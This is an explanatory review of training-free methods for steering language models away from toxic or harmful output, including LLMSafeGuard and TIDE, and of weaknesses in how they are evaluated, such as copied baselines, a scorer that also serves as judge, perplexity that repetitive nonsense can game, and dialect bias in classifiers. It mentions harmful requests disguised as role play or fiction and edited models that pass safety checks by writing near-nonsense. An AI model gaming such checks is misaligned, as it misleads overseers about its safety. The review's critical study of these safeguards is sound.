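In the main test, Dong and colleagues generated 20 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 284 challenging but non-toxic prompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective API.

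| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0.788 | 5.60 | 0.12 |
| Prompt asking for a non-toxic comment | 0.785 | 6.87 | 0.14 |
| GeDi | 0.393 | 28.96 | 0.98 |
| CriticControl | 0.428 | 69.30 | 0.92 |
| ContrastivePrefix | 0.176 | 100.18 | 0.14 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 0.124 | 7.85 | 0.51 |

LLMSafeGuard has the lowest toxicity, but its perplexity is 40 percent higher than the unsteered model's and it takes about four times as long. The toxicity test used GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters and no training to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues ran no toxicity test on a chat model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

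The comparison with ContrastivePrefix is unreliable. ContrastivePrefix, developed by Qian and colleagues, trains two sets of vectors, called prefixes, that work much like DetoxiGen's soft prompt. One prefix makes toxic text more likely, and the other makes non-toxic text more likely. Training also teaches each prefix to make the other kind of text less likely. Without this second objective, toxicity was 51.7 percent instead of 21.7 percent. Only the non-toxic prefix is active during generation, so the method adds little running time.

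Dong and colleagues copied ContrastivePrefix's toxicity and perplexity scores from Qian and colleagues' 2022 paper because, they said, the data and settings were the same. But Qian and colleagues used 203 prompts and generated only 20 tokens. Their unsteered GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 37.18, compared with 5.60 in Dong and colleagues' table. ContrastivePrefix therefore made perplexity 2.7 times as high, not 18 times as the table suggests.

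Both groups removed prompts that Perspective API scored above 0.5, so changes to the API may explain why their numbers of prompts differ. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A newer version of the API would therefore remove fewer prompts.

The LLMSafeGuard abstract reports 29.7 percent less toxicity than the best rival, ContrastivePrefix, but Dong and colleagues copied that rival's score instead of running the method themselves. Of the rivals they did run, GeDi performed best, and LLMSafeGuard's toxicity is 68 percent lower than GeDi's.

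### How much of the fluency comes from beam search

LLMSafeGuard uses beam search, which looks for highly probable text, and such text usually has low perplexity. This gives it an advantage on perplexity over methods that choose tokens in other ways. Dong and colleagues ran GeDi and CriticControl with those methods' published software but didn't run unsteered GPT-2 Medium with the same decoding procedures, so readers can't tell from their table how much of the two methods' higher perplexity comes from steering rather than decoding.

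Perplexities from different papers can't be compared directly. For unsteered GPT-2 Medium, Dong and colleagues report 5.60, while *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) reports 68.52 in a test of sentiment control. It is fairer to compare each method with the unsteered model in the same experiment. When Kim and colleagues tested CriticControl on GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts, perplexity rose 50 percent, from 11.31 to 17.02. This is close to LLMSafeGuard's 40 percent increase, although CriticControl's prompts were easier. Human raters found CriticControl about as fluent as unsteered GPT-2.

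Beam search tends to return nearly identical text, so the 20 continuations for each prompt may differ very little. Dong and colleagues don't report how varied they were.

The search itself might account for some of the reduction in toxicity. The challenging prompts often lead to toxic text, so forcing the model away from its most probable continuation could help even if the filter rejected the wrong candidates. Rejecting the same share of candidates at random would measure this effect, but Dong and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

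*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a related test on Llama-3.1-8B. Its method combines beam search with the predictions of a second, safety-trained model, and each contributed about half of the improvement in safety. ALIGNBEAM's default search also uses a language model to judge the candidates, so the search's share could be quite different for LLMSafeGuard.

### What LLMSafeGuard borrows

LLMSafeGuard doesn't train any new components, but it relies on an existing encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This small model was trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

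The method also needs labelled data. Dong and colleagues took the stored examples from the toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, which was also used to train the methods they compared it with. The ContrastivePrefix result in their table needed fewer labels because it comes from a version that sorts unlabelled comments into two groups, after which a person checks which prefix is toxic. Another version used only 24 labelled examples of each kind and reached a toxicity of 18.8 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for the unlabelled version, though both had high perplexity.

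LLMSafeGuard is less effective with fewer harmful examples. With half of them, toxicity rises from 0.124 to 0.149. With a tenth, it rises to 0.271, still below GeDi's 0.393, and generation takes 0.32 seconds. Dong and colleagues suggest that many toxic comments are so alike that the filter doesn't need all of them.

The threshold is harder to get right. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, nearly every candidate fails and the search never finishes. At 0.4, toxicity is 0.282, and at 0.5 it is 0.526. Dong and colleagues picked 0.3 after comparing results in the same setup as the main test, which probably overstates how well their method works. A different encoder or a new kind of harm could require a different threshold, and an operator would need test data to find it. Adding a rule therefore takes more work than supplying examples, though probably less than training a control model.

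*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a beam search that can't get stuck in this way. The method trains the language model to produce a special marker before unsafe content. At each step, the search discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the marker. Some candidates always survive, but they may all be harmful. The method also requires changing the model's weights.

### Copied passages from books

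Dong and colleagues used the same filter to stop a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from reciting books. They took 100 paragraphs from popular books, including *Harry Potter* and *Lolita*, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue for up to 200 tokens. The filter's stored examples were paragraphs from all the books in the collection.

| Method | Longest copied sequence, in tokens | Perplexity | Seconds |
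|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.09 | 2.31 | 17.6 |
| Prompt asking the model not to plagiarise | 10.08 | 2.67 | 17.9 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 4.03 | 3.95 | 26.3 |

Dong and colleagues call their measure the longest common subsequence, which normally allows gaps between matching tokens. Two English passages of this length would nearly always share more than four tokens if gaps were allowed, so the figures must refer to unbroken sequences. In one example from *Harry Potter*, the unsteered model copied 48 tokens in a row, and LLMSafeGuard reduced this to 6.

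The average fell by 64 percent compared with the unsteered model and by 60 percent compared with the prompt. The abstract gives a reduction of 56.2 percent, which doesn't follow from either comparison. Running time rose by 49 percent, much less than on GPT-2 Medium, partly because the filter needs little computation compared with a 13-billion-parameter model. Perplexity rose by 71 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' statement that quality did not suffer significantly.

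The test shows that LLMSafeGuard can be applied to another task and a larger model, but it does not show that LLMSafeGuard transfers better than trained methods, because none were tested. The filter's examples also included the passages it was meant to block, which would be realistic for a publisher's catalogue but not for books that nobody has stored.

A simple text search might be enough to prevent exact copying. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) describes a method that looks up word sequences in an index during beam search. This added 17.8 percent to the running time of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. However, an index of exact sequences would miss a close paraphrase, which an encoder might detect.

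### What similarity to examples can miss

A general encoder measures how similar two texts are in meaning, but similar texts can differ in how harmful they are. A news report about racist abuse, for instance, may resemble the abuse. GeDi and SASA largely avoid this problem because they also learn from non-toxic comments, but LLMSafeGuard stores only toxic examples. An operator could add harmless examples and reject a candidate only if its closest match is harmful. This would still require no training, but Dong and colleagues didn't try it.

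The copyright test suggests that the filter reacts to more than exact matches. When it stored only a tenth of the paragraphs, the average copied sequence was 7.15 tokens, so the filter kept more than half of its effect even though most of the tested passages were probably no longer stored. It may have rejected text resembling other passages from the same books. It doesn't ban a subject completely, though, since the continuation it accepted in the *Harry Potter* example still explains how students join the school's houses.

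Dong and colleagues did not measure how often LLMSafeGuard alters harmless answers. Other methods can refuse many harmless requests. For the harmless requests in JBB-Benign, *ALIGNBEAM* reports refusal rates of 26 percent for its own method and 38 to 39 percent for filters based on LlamaGuard, a trained safety classifier.

The filter can also miss harm that doesn't resemble any stored example. The encoder should recognise many rewordings of a stored insult, but a polite explanation of how to commit fraud has little in common with abusive comments. The toxicity test wouldn't reveal this failure, since Perspective API can miss politely worded harm too.

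Another difficulty is that LLMSafeGuard compares unfinished text with complete comments. The first few words can make a threat look harmless or a denial look like a threat. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that safety classifiers trained only on complete answers also do worse on partial ones.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method that checks an answer claim by claim. A trained guard model assesses each claim as the steered model writes, and the method goes back to revise any that look too risky. A claim is easier to judge than a few words, but the method depends on a trained control model, which LLMSafeGuard was designed to avoid.

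## TIDE: adjusting the prompt until a toxicity score falls

TIDE lets the steered model finish a continuation, scores it with Perspective API, and adjusts the prompt until the score falls below 0.5. Scoring finished text avoids a weakness of LLMSafeGuard, which evaluates unfinished text that is easy to misjudge. TIDE changes only the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model, and leaves the words as they are. Saglam and Kalogerias presented the method in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

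### Finding a direction from scores alone

The ideal way to adjust the embeddings would be to compute the gradient, the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, and move the opposite way. But Perspective API returns only a score, so TIDE has to estimate the gradient by trial and error:

1. The steered model continues the prompt with 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores the result.
2. TIDE makes N copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds different random noise to each.
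3. The model continues each noisy copy, and Perspective API scores these continuations too.
4. TIDE uses the differences in score to estimate the direction of rising toxicity, and moves the original embeddings a fixed distance the other way.
5. If the new embeddings point in too different a direction from the original ones, TIDE pulls them back.
6. The model continues the prompt from the new embeddings. TIDE stops if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise starts another round, up to a maximum of ten.

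The estimate in step 4 is

g = (1/N) Σ_i [Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)] / μ · U_i

X is the table of embeddings, with one row per token, and Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from it. U_i is a table of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution, and μ sets the size of the noise. The fraction is a finite difference, the change in score divided by the size of the noise. The estimate g is therefore an average of the noise tables, each weighted by how much it raised or lowered the score. The step is

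X_new = X − η · g / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖, the length of g, gives every step the same length η.

Suppose the current continuation scores 0.80, μ is 0.1 and N is 2. The first noise table lowers the score to 0.60 and the second raises it to 0.85. Their weights are −2 and 0.5, so g = −U₁ + 0.25 U₂. Subtracting g moves the embeddings towards the first noise table and slightly away from the second.

For GPT-2 Large, Saglam and Kalogerias use only eight noisy copies, although a prompt of 15 tokens has 15 × 1,280 = 19,200 embedding values. If the score changed in proportion to small changes in those values, the estimated direction would be almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. This imprecision doesn't seem to matter much. Tests with 1 to 128 copies didn't show that more copies reliably lower toxicity, and Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction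 is enough. The direction may also hardly matter, and TIDE may work mainly because it gets several attempts.

Step 5 sets a loose limit, a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with the original embeddings, which allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. Even so, the adjusted embeddings always decoded back to the original tokens, so the model can evidently respond to changes too small to turn one token into another.

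### Earlier methods at a low temperature

Saglam and Kalogerias re-ran several earlier methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They sampled three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1 and scored them all with the same version of Perspective API.

Two of the methods change the model's activations. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues) uses a prompt that provokes toxic text to find a toxic direction, then moves the activations the opposite way. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds the average difference in activations between toxic texts and GPT-4's polite rewrites of them. It weights this difference at each place in the model by how well a trained probe separates the two kinds of text there.

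| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.591 | 4.13 | 0.639 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 | 0.562 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 | 0.250 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 6.63 | 0.321 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 | 0.062 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 | 0.120 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 | 0.046 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 4.20 | 0.621 |
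| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 | 0.003 |

DeStein and the stronger setting of RAD reach lower average toxicity than TIDE, but their text is less fluent. RAD has a toxicity of 0.209 at almost the same perplexity as TIDE, about a third higher than TIDE's toxicity. TIDE has by far the lowest toxic rate, largely because of its stopping rule.

The weak result for DExperts is odd, since the method cut toxicity by 43 percent in its own 2021 test on easier prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias don't explain the result. The settings may partly explain it, because they tuned TIDE but ran the other methods with default settings, apart from trying several values of β for RAD and SASA. They chose TIDE's settings from 126 combinations, using about 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that made GPT-2 especially toxic. Some of those prompts were probably also in the test set.

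### Why SASA fails when one token dominates

SASA performs about as badly as no steering. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature, which puts nearly all the probability on one token, so SASA's adjustments shift very little of it. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the ratio between them grows from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at temperature 0.1. SASA's scores for all the candidates add up to 1, so any two may differ only slightly, and the boost to the safer token may be too small to outweigh that ratio.

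As Ko and colleagues describe it, SASA also adjusts only the tokens in the nucleus. If the software applies the temperature before selecting the nucleus, the most likely token may be the only one left, and SASA can't change the choice. That would explain why raising β from 10 to 500 lowered toxicity only from 0.592 to 0.557 on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel designed RAD to score a fixed number of candidate tokens, however improbable, so there are always alternatives to the most likely one.

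At temperature 1.0, SASA works on GPT-2 Large again. With β = 100 and 25 continuations per prompt, it cut average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, close to the 0.433 that Ko and colleagues reported. On Qwen3-4B, however, it barely reduced toxicity even at this temperature (0.589 to 0.558), so a peaked distribution can't fully explain SASA's weak results.

### Newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested TIDE on three newer models, again at a temperature of 0.1. The table compares TIDE with the RAD setting whose perplexity is closest to TIDE's.

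| Steered model | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Unsteered | 0.572 | 3.54 | 0.617 |
| | RAD, β = 75 | 0.194 | 5.19 | 0.098 |
| | TIDE | 0.184 | 5.21 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unsteered | 0.341 | 4.28 | 0.295 |
| | RAD, β = 10 | 0.275 | 4.41 | 0.202 |
| | TIDE | 0.144 | 4.20 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Unsteered | 0.547 | 3.36 | 0.588 |
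| | RAD, β = 50 | 0.206 | 4.31 | 0.121 |
| | TIDE | 0.151 | 4.57 | 0.002 |

TIDE's advantage is clearest on Qwen3-4B, where it more than halves toxicity without raising perplexity. RAD reaches the same toxicity only at β = 75, where its perplexity is 5.33. On Llama 3.1-8B the two methods perform almost equally well, and about 70 of the 1,199 prompts still produced a toxic continuation with TIDE.

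The table leaves out DeStein, which had the lowest toxicity in the GPT-2 table, because Saglam and Kalogerias ran it only on GPT-2. But Li and colleagues had already used it on several larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it cut average maximum toxicity from 0.539 to 0.296. DeStein also took only 14 percent longer than unsteered GPT-2 Large in their test, so it would have been a useful comparison.

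TIDE also changes text that needs no correction. In the published pseudocode, it takes a step before first checking the stopping rule. When given the openings of encyclopedia articles from BOLD, unsteered Llama 3.1-8B wrote something toxic for only 0.3 percent of the prompts. Correcting those alone could have lowered average maximum toxicity by at most 0.003, but it fell by 0.012, from 0.044 to 0.032. Fluency didn't suffer, since perplexity barely changed (3.79 to 3.77), but perplexity doesn't measure whether the new continuations were less accurate or less relevant.

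### Running time

On Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE took 9.0 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 1.0 for RAD. On GPT-2 Large, it took 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.6. A few difficult prompts account for much of this time, since the median on Llama was only 3.3 seconds. On the challenging prompts, TIDE averaged from 1.63 rounds with Qwen3-4B to 3.17 with GPT-2 Large. On the milder prompts of AttaQ and BOLD, it averaged close to one.

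TIDE does more computation than these times suggest. Each round on Llama requires 17 continuations, so 3.15 rounds require about 54 for one answer. As with SASA's candidates, a GPU with spare capacity can process each batch almost as fast as a single text, but a busy server can't.

Whether avoiding training justifies the delay depends on how many answers an operator needs, though Saglam and Kalogerias consider the delay a mild drawback. If training a reward model for RAD took ten hours on the same hardware, RAD would make up that time after about 4,500 prompts like these on Llama. TIDE therefore makes most sense for small jobs, or for models and rules that change often.

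### Does TIDE train nothing?

The paper's title, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, accurately describes what the operator does. Tuning μ, N and η is a kind of fitting, but it involves only three numbers per model.

Jigsaw, however, had to train Perspective API on a large collection of labelled comments, and TIDE relies on that training at every step. RAD also depends on a trained scorer, but it needs no new training either if the operator downloads the reward model that Deng and Raffel published. In practice, the two methods differ because TIDE works with any scorer that returns a graded score for finished text, while RAD needs one that can judge unfinished text quickly.

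This flexibility will be necessary once Jigsaw closes Perspective API. It would also let an operator avoid sending dozens of drafts per answer to an outside company.

### The scorer is also the judge

TIDE searches for text that gets a low score from Perspective API, and Perspective API then grades the result. The other methods don't use Perspective API while generating text. The toxic rate is tied even more closely to TIDE, because it uses the same 0.5 threshold as TIDE's stopping rule. A toxic rate of 0.003 therefore mostly shows that the search failed on about four of the 1,199 prompts.

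At temperature 1.0, for example, TIDE's toxic rate on GPT-2 Large was exactly zero with 25 continuations for each prompt. Its stopping rule in that test required only that the average score of eight continuations be below 0.5. If the 25 continuations had been freshly drawn, some would surely have exceeded 0.5 on at least a few prompts, so the reported scores had probably already passed the stopping test.

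Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to pass a toxic answer by mistake. Suppose it wrongly passes one toxic answer in ten, and the model writes only toxic answers. A single check lets a toxic answer through 10 percent of the time. If TIDE checks ten different answers and the mistakes are independent, at least one gets through 65 percent of the time.

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE has access to the judge. In reply, they scored the same continuations with Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier. By both measures, TIDE was less toxic than RAD at similar perplexity, but the size of the advantage changed:

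| Steered model | TIDE's toxicity relative to RAD's, by Perspective API | By Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25% lower | 6% lower |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5% lower | 3% lower |
| Gemma 2-2B | 27% lower | 23% lower |
| Qwen3-4B | 48% lower | 62% lower |

TIDE loses most of its advantage on GPT-2 Large but keeps it on Gemma and Qwen. The Gemma and Qwen results are good evidence that TIDE does more than exploit quirks of one classifier.

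Detoxify isn't a fully independent check, though. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its training data come from three competitions run by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. The two classifiers are therefore likely to miss some of the same things, such as contempt in polite language. RAD, which was also trained on Jigsaw's comments, may benefit from the overlap too. Human ratings would have been a better check, but the paper reports none.

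### Would resampling do as well?

Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare TIDE with drawing several ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the lowest toxicity score. This is the most important missing comparison, and the simplest. The alternative uses the same scorer and needs no noise, gradient estimate or access to embeddings.

On GPT-2 Large, TIDE generates about 29 continuations per prompt. If only one ordinary continuation in ten were clean, 29 independent draws would include a clean one 95 percent of the time. At temperature 1.0, TIDE averages eight continuations for each score, or about 160 per prompt. Resampling that many times would produce a clean continuation more than 99 percent of the time, even if only 3 percent were clean.

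Resampling would work less well at a temperature of 0.1, because the draws would be nearly identical. An operator could raise the temperature for the retries, but the text would lose some fluency. TIDE may still have an advantage on prompts where almost every ordinary continuation is toxic, since changing the embeddings can make rare continuations likely. A second test would be to run TIDE with steps in random directions. If that worked equally well, the gradient estimate would be adding nothing.

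Resampling also works with any model, whereas TIDE must feed altered embeddings into the steered model, and most commercial interfaces accept only text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, that this rules out models offered only through such an interface. Calling TIDE "black-box" is therefore a little generous, even though it needs no access to logits or internal activations.

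### From profanity to dangerous answers

The follow-up describes TIDE's original target as "surface-level profanity" and applies the same procedure to chat models, now with OpenAI's Moderation API as the scorer. This free classifier covers 13 kinds of harm, including violence and illicit activity. The method tries to lower whichever of the 13 scores is highest, and stops when all 13 are below 0.1.

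Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 harmful requests disguised as role play or fiction. The number of prompts whose answers the API flagged fell from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1-8B and from 165 to zero for Qwen3-14B. For Gemma 3-1B, the smallest model, it fell only from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's embeddings may leave too little room for the search, or that its safety training may be too limited. They conclude that the method strengthens existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

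The paper also compares TIDE with RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over the resulting answers. RESTA left 199 of the 218 prompts flagged on Llama. Noise alone evidently does little, but RESTA doesn't use the moderation scores to choose an answer, so the result doesn't show whether resampling would match TIDE.

The Moderation API is again used both to guide the method and to evaluate it. This also affects the over-refusal test, which used 210 harmless requests with suspicious wording. Saglam and Kalogerias found that moderation scores didn't rise on these requests, and took this to confirm that the method doesn't push models towards refusing. But a needless refusal would normally get a low moderation score too. The early stop probably protects most harmless requests, since their answers already score below 0.1, but measuring over-refusal would require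 checking whether the answers were still helpful.

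## What human raters found when classifiers judged the text clean

TIDE's low toxicity scores come from classifiers alone. For some older methods, a group mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did ask people. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three remedies, alone and in combination:

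- They filtered the training data, removing every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and trained the model again from scratch. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22 percent of the documents remained.
- They filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped when a separately trained classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the one with the lowest score.
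- They used PPLM, which shifts the model's activations at each token.

The first remedy changes the model's weights, so only the other two are steering methods. The table shows the toxic rate over 25 continuations, as scored by Perspective API, and the rank correlation between Perspective API's scores and human ratings (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation).

| Method | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, harmless prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
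|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

The output filter is close to the resampling test missing from the TIDE paper. It easily beats PPLM with at most four attempts per continuation, so resampling is a serious alternative to more elaborate methods.

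### Where people and the classifier disagreed

Welbl and colleagues picked 300 continuations per setting for people to rate. They deliberately included many with high scores and corrected for this when averaging the ratings. At least three people rated each text, following instructions adapted from Perspective API's.

On average, human ratings and classifier scores fell together as the interventions got stronger, so the methods reduced toxicity and had not simply hidden it from the classifier. Raters and the classifier disagreed about the texts that still scored high. Welbl and colleagues show that among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 while the average human rating fell almost to zero under the strongest interventions, so most of these high scores were false positives.

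This can happen even if the classifier gets no worse. If it wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless texts, false alarms will outnumber correct flags once nearly all the text is harmless. The correlations in the table don't fall steadily, though. Adding PPLM to the two filters brought the correlation back to 0.49, but only three texts in that setting scored above 0.75, too few to show whether high scores had become more reliable.

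Many of the false alarms involved words for minority groups. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 4.1 percent from the unmodified model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2 percent from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One researcher read 50 such continuations and judged 32 percent harmless, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear.

Welbl and colleagues found that raters tended to agree with the classifier more on longer texts. They used texts of up to 100 tokens that ended with a complete sentence. They note that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. The main tests of DExperts, self-debiasing and TIDE all used 20-token continuations.

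### Text about and by minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the retrained models predict existing text, using the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Filtering at 0.05 raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, an increase of about 19 percent in perplexity. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one with a third of its parameters.

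The damage was uneven. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models predicted those about female actors less well. Among four ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unmodified model had predicted these better than sentences about European Americans. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the paper's term for the variety associated with white speakers.

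Filtering the output seemed to do little harm by this measure, with a loss increase of 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss can hardly detect bias in an output filter. Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

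If ε is 0.01 and n is 100, the loss rises by at most 0.046, or about 5 percent in perplexity. A filter could reject 99 percent of texts about women and still stay within this limit.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found larger differences with steering methods. The study applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten texts. It then measured perplexity on matched versions of harmless tweets in African American and White-aligned English, and on other tweets that mention minority identities.

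PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. With GeDi, stronger steering widened the gap between the dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

That ratio exaggerates the harm to generated text. Perplexity on existing tweets rises sharply whenever a method makes a word in the tweet nearly impossible, but a steered model generating its own text can use another word. GeDi's usual setting, ω = 30, gave nearly infinite perplexity on the tweets, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison. Yet human raters had found the text GeDi generated at ω = 30 almost as fluent as GPT-2's.

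Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare steered and unsteered continuations of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. All the methods reduced toxicity, though the output filter did poorly because GPT-2 rarely continues a toxic prompt harmlessly. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often with those prompts as with White-aligned ones.

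Both groups trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and minority groups are often mentioned in comments that attack them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews an experiment in which annotators were much less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect.

The classifier's bias can also make a method look less fair than it is. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the classifier gave the unmodified model a toxic rate of 72 percent for African American English and 59 percent for White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

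Newer trained components have similar faults. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were, on average, 4 percent less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English, and that they favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in the dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that safety filters for image generators still react to features of dialect instead of the meaning of a request.

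### When the scorer changes

Even a fair classifier's scores can't be compared reliably if the classifier changes between measurements. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, about six months after it launched. Only 13 models' scores changed, but that was enough to change the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its outputs classified as toxic fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent.

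UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had an average maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent in its own paper, which compared it with rivals' scores copied from the 2021 DExperts paper. A few months after publication, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts from UDDIA and its rivals. UDDIA's score fell to 23.6 percent, but it compared less well with those rivals than it had in the original paper.

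Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that a fixed reference remains after the service closes. The scores will help researchers test replacement classifiers against Perspective, but they can't cover newly generated text. The TIDE follow-up uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which has the same weakness as Perspective because OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.

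### Why perplexity is a weak measure of quality

Let G be the distribution of texts that a method generates and R the distribution that the judging model expects. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the logarithm of perplexity into two parts:

log perplexity = [H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)] / length

H(G) is the entropy of the generated texts, a measure of their variety. Perplexity therefore falls if the distribution of the texts moves closer to the judging model's, but it also falls if the texts become less varied. A generator gets the best possible score by always writing the single text to which the judging model assigns the highest probability.

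Franca and Tong built a generator that lists the 400 most common tokens in order, starting with a comma and "the", and then repeats the list. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Repetition lowers perplexity even more. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each 12 times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. In a slightly different sample, removing just the final punctuation mark raised it from 169 to 280. They found that perplexity becomes fairly stable only above about 100 tokens, five times the length of the texts in the usual toxicity test.

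Repetitive nonsense can also pass a safety classifier, so it can do well on both measures at once. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found this in models whose weights had been edited to make them safer. Unsafe answers nearly vanished, but three of the six models wrote almost nothing except repetitions such as "Car. Car. Car." Steering activations carries a similar risk. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity after such interventions didn't match how coherent the text was.

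Perplexity can also penalise a method for working as intended, because steering pushes a model away from its most probable words. This raises perplexity whether or not a reader would notice any loss of quality. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, reports that a similar adjustment to the logits doubled perplexity, and gives the figure "only because it is customary".

The sampling method and the judging model can affect perplexity as much as the steering does. Unsteered GPT-2 Large, for example, has a perplexity of 25.5 in the DExperts paper but 4.13 in the TIDE paper. Even a comparison within one experiment needs a check for repetitive text.

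### Are newer judges closer to people?

Researchers increasingly use large language models as judges, and these agree well with people on openly abusive text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measured agreement on online posts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.72. In human-written GitHub discussions, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found 4 toxic threads among 4,800 that a model had passed, and 7 harmless ones among the 200 it had flagged. By contrast, Perspective API's accuracy was no better than chance on the test set in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025).

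Text written by language models is harder to judge. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate speech detectors do worse on the output of newer models. A follow-up, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), compared a language-model judge with human labels on 900 new outputs. The judge matched the human labels 91 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged 58 texts as hateful, about a fifth of all the texts it flagged, and missed 19 hateful ones.

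Automated judges of chat answers can make the same kind of mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on steering models that take audio input, compares a judge with people on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. If only 1 percent of the answers had been unsafe, a judge with these error rates would be right about only 7 percent of the answers it flagged. The problem that Welbl and colleagues found would therefore recur wherever steering works well enough to make unsafe answers rare.

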